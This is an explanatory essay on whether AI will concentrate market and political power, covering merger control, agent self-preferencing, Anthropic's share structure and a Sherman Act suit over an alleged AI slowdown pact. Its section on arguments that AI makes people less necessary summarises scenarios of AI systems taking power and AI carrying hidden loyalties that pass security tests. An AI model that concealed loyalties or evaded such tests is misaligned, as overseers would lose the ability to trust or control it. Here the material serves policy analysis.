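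Stricter merger control would stop the largest companies from buying their competitors or binding them through partnerships. Küsters and Kullas want fast reviews of major AI partnerships, because a typical investigation takes three to five years and the market can change direction several times in that time. This uncertainty is also an argument against intervening, because an authority could block a deal to prevent a dominant position that would have disappeared anyway. A young company that can't accept money from a cloud giant may also never be able to afford a competitive model. In a bust, a failing company might have to either sell to a large rival or close. Merger control also has no effect on a company like Google that builds its own chips, models and agents.

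Limits on self-preferencing would forbid a company from favouring its own products or those of paying partners. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, by Sally Hubbard, proposes that policymakers ensure that agents work for their users or that users know when an agent is working for a corporation. Disclosure is the easier rule to enforce, but people may ignore the notice, as many ignore the labels on search advertisements. Favouritism would be harder to prove, because a flight that Google's agent recommends through Google's own service may be the best option, and agents give different people different answers for good reasons. Strict limits could also prevent useful combinations, such as an agent that reads its user's calendar before booking a trip.

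The OECD favours monitoring the market closely and helping smaller firms get computing power, data and skills. It accepts that acting early may hamper innovation, but acting late may leave dominant positions that are hard to undo. Kaltheuner and Saari doubt that public money for European computing centres and model developers will help much while start-ups end up selling to American companies or depending on them. Independent agents that take no payments from sellers would avoid some of these problems, but they would have to charge their users, and many people may prefer a free agent that earns commissions.

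## From market power to political power

Many people who worry that AI will concentrate markets also worry that it will concentrate political power. If the worry starts from firm sizes, it is a chain with four links:

1. Mid-sized firms lose jobs and sales as a group.
2. Income moves to a few companies and to the owners of capital, which means assets such as data centres, factories and shares.
3. These owners use their wealth to influence politics.
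4. Advanced AI weakens the limits on power that come from needing many workers, managers and independent businesses.

If each link had an even chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 6 percent chance. That figure would understate the political danger, because the later links don't depend on the first. Even in an economy full of mid-sized firms, AI could move income to capital owners or let a government manage without soldiers. The first link is unproven, since US employment data show no lasting decline among mid-sized firms.

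### From firm size to income

If a 100-person agency loses all its clients to small studios, most of the income still goes to the people who do the work. If a large rival wins the clients instead and serves them with 20 people and AI, much of the money that paid wages goes to the rival's shareholders, to its AI supplier or to clients through lower fees. But the agency could also keep its clients and cut 80 of its own jobs, which would move income away from workers without any firm closing.

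There is little sign yet of a large shift in income away from workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts US workers' share of national output at around 60 percent for over a century. Some measures of that share began falling around 2000, long before generative AI.

The forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) warn that capital's share of income could rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs remain. Suppose output doubles from $100 to $200 while workers' share falls from 60 to 30 percent. Workers still receive $60, but capital owners' income rises from $40 to $140, so workers have a much smaller share of the money available to spend, invest or donate.

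Trammell and Patel go further in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They expect full automation to make inequality rise indefinitely, because the rich save more than the poor and can earn higher returns. The economist Brian Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital can crowd out labour's share in this way only if

*r* > δ + ρ

at every level of accumulation, forever. Here *r* is the return on capital, δ is the rate at which it wears out, and ρ is what savers require for putting off spending. If data centres lose 5 percent of their value a year and savers want 3 percent, the return has to stay above 8 percent however many data centres there are. A shortage of land would eventually push it down. Albrecht's objection is strong against endless accumulation, but he acknowledges a different route, in which AI makes labour worthless however much capital exists.

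Even a large shift of income towards capital need not enrich only a few people, because pension funds also own shares and a government could own some on behalf of its citizens. How concentrated income becomes depends on who owns the AI companies, their suppliers and their customers, which is separate from how many people each firm employs.

### Does the money buy influence?

A recent request by AI companies shows that wealth can give companies access to politicians without getting them the policy they want. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading AI developers slow down together. He asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that the developers could hold certain safety conversations. President Trump rejected calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no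 world" in which he would support an exemption (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Amodei was among the AI executives who met Trump at the White House later that month. The administration nevertheless dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", or building a barrier against competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). This was only one request, though, and an unusually visible one. Companies may do much better on matters that few voters follow, such as how quickly they can deduct the cost of a data centre from their taxes.

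Kulveit and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which economic power shapes policy and policy then adds to economic power. The mechanism is plausible, but concentration has risen before without ending democracy. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann found that the largest US corporations have greatly increased their share of corporate assets since the early 1930s. Over the same period, the United States created Social Security and outlawed racial discrimination in voting. Large companies may also have gained influence in those decades, but not enough to prevent these major reforms.

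### Do mid-sized businesses hold bigger ones in check?

Some historical evidence suggests that independent businesses can organise against dominant ones. In 1936 American wholesalers and independent grocers helped to win the Robinson-Patman Act, which limited the discounts that suppliers could give to chains such as A&P. This supports the idea that independent businesses can act as a political check on dominant firms, but they were defending their own sales, and the Act may have raised prices for shoppers. Many of the independents were also too small to count as mid-sized.

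Lobbying tends to favour large firms because one company can have enough at stake to pay for it alone. Suppose a proposed rule would cost an industry $10 million a year and a campaign against it costs $200,000. A company with half the market would lose $5 million a year, so it has a strong reason to pay for the campaign. If 100 equal firms shared the market, each would lose $100,000, so none would pay for the campaign alone. They would need a trade association, and each would be tempted to let the others fund it. Mid-sized firms can afford membership fees more easily than one-person businesses, but their owners often want the same tax cuts and lighter rules as large companies.

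Mid-sized firms seem to have very little bargaining power over AI suppliers. If the roughly 88,000 US firms with 100 to 499 employees each spent $12,500 a year on AI, the median for smaller firms in Baslandze and colleagues' survey, they would spend $1.1 billion in total. Even if all of that went to Anthropic, it would be less than 2 percent of the company's revenue, which is running at about $68 billion a year. Average spending is probably well above the median, because a few firms spend far more than the rest, but even at five times the median the share would be only about 8 percent.

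Local finance may also check a powerful company's influence. In a region with several mid-sized banks, a business owner who has quarrelled with the company, or a newspaper that has criticised it, can borrow elsewhere if one bank refuses. This check depends on the number of independent lenders, which mergers could reduce whether or not AI changes the size of the banks' customers.

The best argument that mid-sized firms check political power is probably that they have many separate owners, who don't all depend on the same employer, politician or customer. If firms become larger and more centralised, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig forecast, there would be fewer of these owners. A fall in headcount need not reduce their number, because an owner who replaces 150 staff with AI keeps an independent income and may have more money to spend on politics.

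### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows that control of an AI company can be far more concentrated than its ownership. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of shares, and the table shows four of them.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
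|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | 49.9% between all holders | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up about 10 percent of the company by Lichtenberg's figures. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company and the same 50.1 percent of the vote, a share that issuing new stock cannot dilute.

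A majority of the seven founders decides how to use the Class F share, so four people can control the vote today, and two could if only three founders were left. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Anthropic still considers it fair to describe Mann as a co-founder, although he is not one of the seven.

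The trust is meant to balance the founders. It has five seats, one of them empty, and its members include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

This structure has both advantages and risks for safety. Investors who want faster growth cannot force the founders to drop a costly precaution, but investors also cannot force them to adopt one. According to the filing, Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any shareholder vote.

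Founder control is common and is not evidence of market power. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. A founder who holds every vote still cannot raise prices much if the company has many strong rivals. The concern is what a few people could decide if governments, armies and most businesses came to rely on one such company's AI. The number of mid-sized firms among its customers would barely affect who made those decisions.

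### Arguments that AI will make people less necessary

The fourth link has the least direct evidence, because it concerns AI that could do nearly all the work people do now. Each of the four best-known arguments for it gives a different reason why people would lose power.

**Gradual disempowerment.** Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems need people's work, so even a selfish employer or ruler has to keep many people alive, trained and reasonably cooperative. If AI does the work, the second reason disappears. The first also gets weaker, because a strike achieves little when the employer can run without the strikers, and a boycott achieves less when the boycotters have less to spend.

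Market power can turn into political power even if no company or AI system seeks it. A firm that checks every AI decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, so competition pushes firms to stop checking. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for staff but have few such obligations for AI. As people expect more automation, they invest less in learning the skills it threatens, which makes further automation more attractive. A government that relies on taxes from AI profits rather than wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

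The argument doesn't depend on mid-sized firms declining or on a few people ending up in charge. Competition among a thousand firms of 200 people could push them to hand decisions to AI faster than a secure monopoly would, and Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to AI systems themselves.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technology advances uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. This is a serious weakness. If millions of people lost their jobs, they might vote for strict limits or disrupt the industry while they still had the power. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to notice their loss of influence but doubt that they could coordinate, because economic pressure also affects politics and culture.

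**The intelligence curse.** In some countries that depend on oil revenue, rulers neglect their citizens because the state's money doesn't come from citizens' work. Drago and Laine (*The Intelligence Curse*, 2025) expect AI to give governments and companies everywhere a similar incentive. Governments don't always act on this incentive. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them afterwards, but it still needed people to run its schools, police and industries.

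Of the four arguments, this one covers firm size in the most detail. Drago and Laine think white-collar work in medium-to-large firms is uniquely exposed to automation, while jobs in small businesses are less clearly defined and harder to automate. They describe "pyramid replacement", in which a firm first hires fewer beginners, then cuts junior staff, and later replaces managers and perhaps executives. In their example, AI does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the employee costs. Regulation, unions and the need for trust could slow the process.

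In this account, automation would shrink many mid-sized firms, but their shrinking would not cause the curse. The curse could also take hold in an economy with more firms than today if few of them needed staff. So far the evidence covers only junior hiring, and studies disagree on how much AI has reduced it.

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay included in modified form in Drago and Laine's series, argues that AI will make human work less important relative to factories, data centres and other capital. People without capital now gain influence by being unusually good at something others need. If AI can do it better, those who already have power will be more effective and harder to displace.

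According to a note added to the essay, its main concern is society's weaker incentive to care about people at all, rather than inequality between them. The number of mid-sized firms therefore matters only indirectly. A founder who builds a 200-person company from nothing is an example of the mobility that the essay expects to end. If many small firms were still growing into mid-sized ones, that would be evidence that it hadn't ended yet. Once AI could do the founder's job too, new companies might mostly belong to people who were already rich.

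Even then, the ranking of the rich might change, though that would not help people who own nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay points out that people who are more willing to wait will save more and slowly gain influence over the rest. Value could also move to whatever remained scarce, such as electricity or land, whose owners may not be today's richest investors.

**AI-enabled coups.** A coup normally needs soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the state running. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power without them. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into AI systems, such as military robots that pass security tests and later obey someone else. A few insiders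 could also keep exclusive access to AI that outperforms human experts in weapons development, strategic planning or cyberattacks.

Mid-sized firms hardly matter to this argument. Ten thousand healthy 300-person companies would offer little protection if an army consisted of robots that obeyed one person. The number of leading AI developers matters much more, because an advantage is harder to keep secret or exclusive when several companies have similar systems. Concentration among AI suppliers is therefore far more relevant to this risk than concentration among advertising agencies.

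### Replies and their limits

Cheap AI gives small groups abilities that only large organisations used to have. A local campaign group can now analyse a thousand-page budget, and a small company can draft a complaint to a regulator without hiring a law firm. Drago and Laine propose giving ordinary people access to AI to prevent the curse. But large organisations get cheaper AI too. If a tenants' group can write ten objections a day and a property company can write ten thousand, the tenants may have less influence than before, even though they can do more.

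Open-weight models limit a supplier's power over its customers. For example, a company cannot cut off a newspaper that runs the model on its own computers. These models offer less protection if power comes from owning vast numbers of chips, because a free model running on one machine can do far less than the same model running on a million. Spreading AI widely also makes sabotage by a small group more likely, even though it makes a monopoly on force less likely. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that as capabilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos models reach competitors and eventually open models, fewer people will be needed to attack important digital systems at a critical political moment.

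Governments can also tax the gains and share them out. Trammell and Ho set out the main proposals for doing this but leave aside how a state would raise the revenue once wages no longer provided much of it. Taxing AI profits or computing power is technically possible, but Kulveit and colleagues question whether a government would keep paying citizens it no longer depended on. That is a reason to settle the rules early, while workers can still strike and taxes on wages still fund the state. Shares in AI companies that citizens owned outright might be harder to take away than a yearly payment.

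Relying on the state has its own danger because states already have armies, police and courts. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of Forethought's report, lists heads of state and military officials among the most likely plotters, along with the leaders of AI projects. A recent dispute shows that governments can pressure AI companies, as well as the reverse. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court ruled in August 2026 that a supply-chain designation by the US Department of War was unlawful retaliation, which suggests that courts still limit what a government can do to a company. Breaking up large AI developers might reduce their political power but leave them less able to resist a government that wanted to misuse their technology.

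### The lawsuit over slowing down

Competition among AI developers limits their market power, but it can also discourage them from taking precautions. Suppose two developers could each spend two extra months testing a new model. A developer that waited alone would lose $600 million in sales to its rival, but if both waited, each would lose $100 million. A developer that valued the extra testing at $300 million would wait only as part of an agreement, and even then it would be tempted to release first and take the other's customers.

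On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI progress (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrict competition. Amodei's essay called for "industry-wide coordination" to limit the pace of progress, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. The subscribers also allege that company representatives had been meeting regularly since July.

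The case is unusual because it rests on public statements instead of leaked documents. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint treats Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's reply that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one as proof of intent. The subscribers do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to an agreement to do so together.

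That distinction is clear in law but may be hard to apply. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow frontier development on its own, because it thinks the rest of the plan has to cover the whole industry.

The alleged harm is also unusual because no price has gone up. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a model that would have been worth $30 a month to them by next summer, but a slowdown leaves it worth $28. They lose $2 a month, and US antitrust law lets successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses. To prove that loss, the subscribers would have to show how fast the models would have improved without the agreement. They concede that it had not yet affected any product when they sued. No court has tested the claims, and the first case conference is set for 23 December.

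A slowdown could benefit a company even if it cared nothing about safety. If every developer cut its spending on computing and infrastructure by a tenth, Anthropic would save about $1 billion a quarter without falling behind its rivals. This is why competition authorities distrust agreements between rivals even when the stated purpose is good. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the companies' sincerity in seeking both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

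If the limits slowed only the four leaders, smaller developers would have time to catch up, and the market for AI models might become less concentrated. But if the limits became rules for every developer and only the largest could afford to comply, the leaders would gain the moat that critics fear.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. The Justice Department can already issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that developers have more room to work together on safety than the debate over an exemption suggests. For example, companies that share a test for dangerous behaviour can each still decide when to release their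 next model, which they could not do if they agreed on a release date.

One expert doubted that safety could legally justify suppressing competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision. The court rejected an engineers' society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. If judges treated AI the same way, a private agreement to slow AI development could be illegal even if it made everyone safer.

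Limits set by law would avoid this problem because they would not depend on an agreement between competitors. The subscribers say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Regulation carries the least legal risk, but it is the route the federal government is least willing to take because the president currently opposes it.
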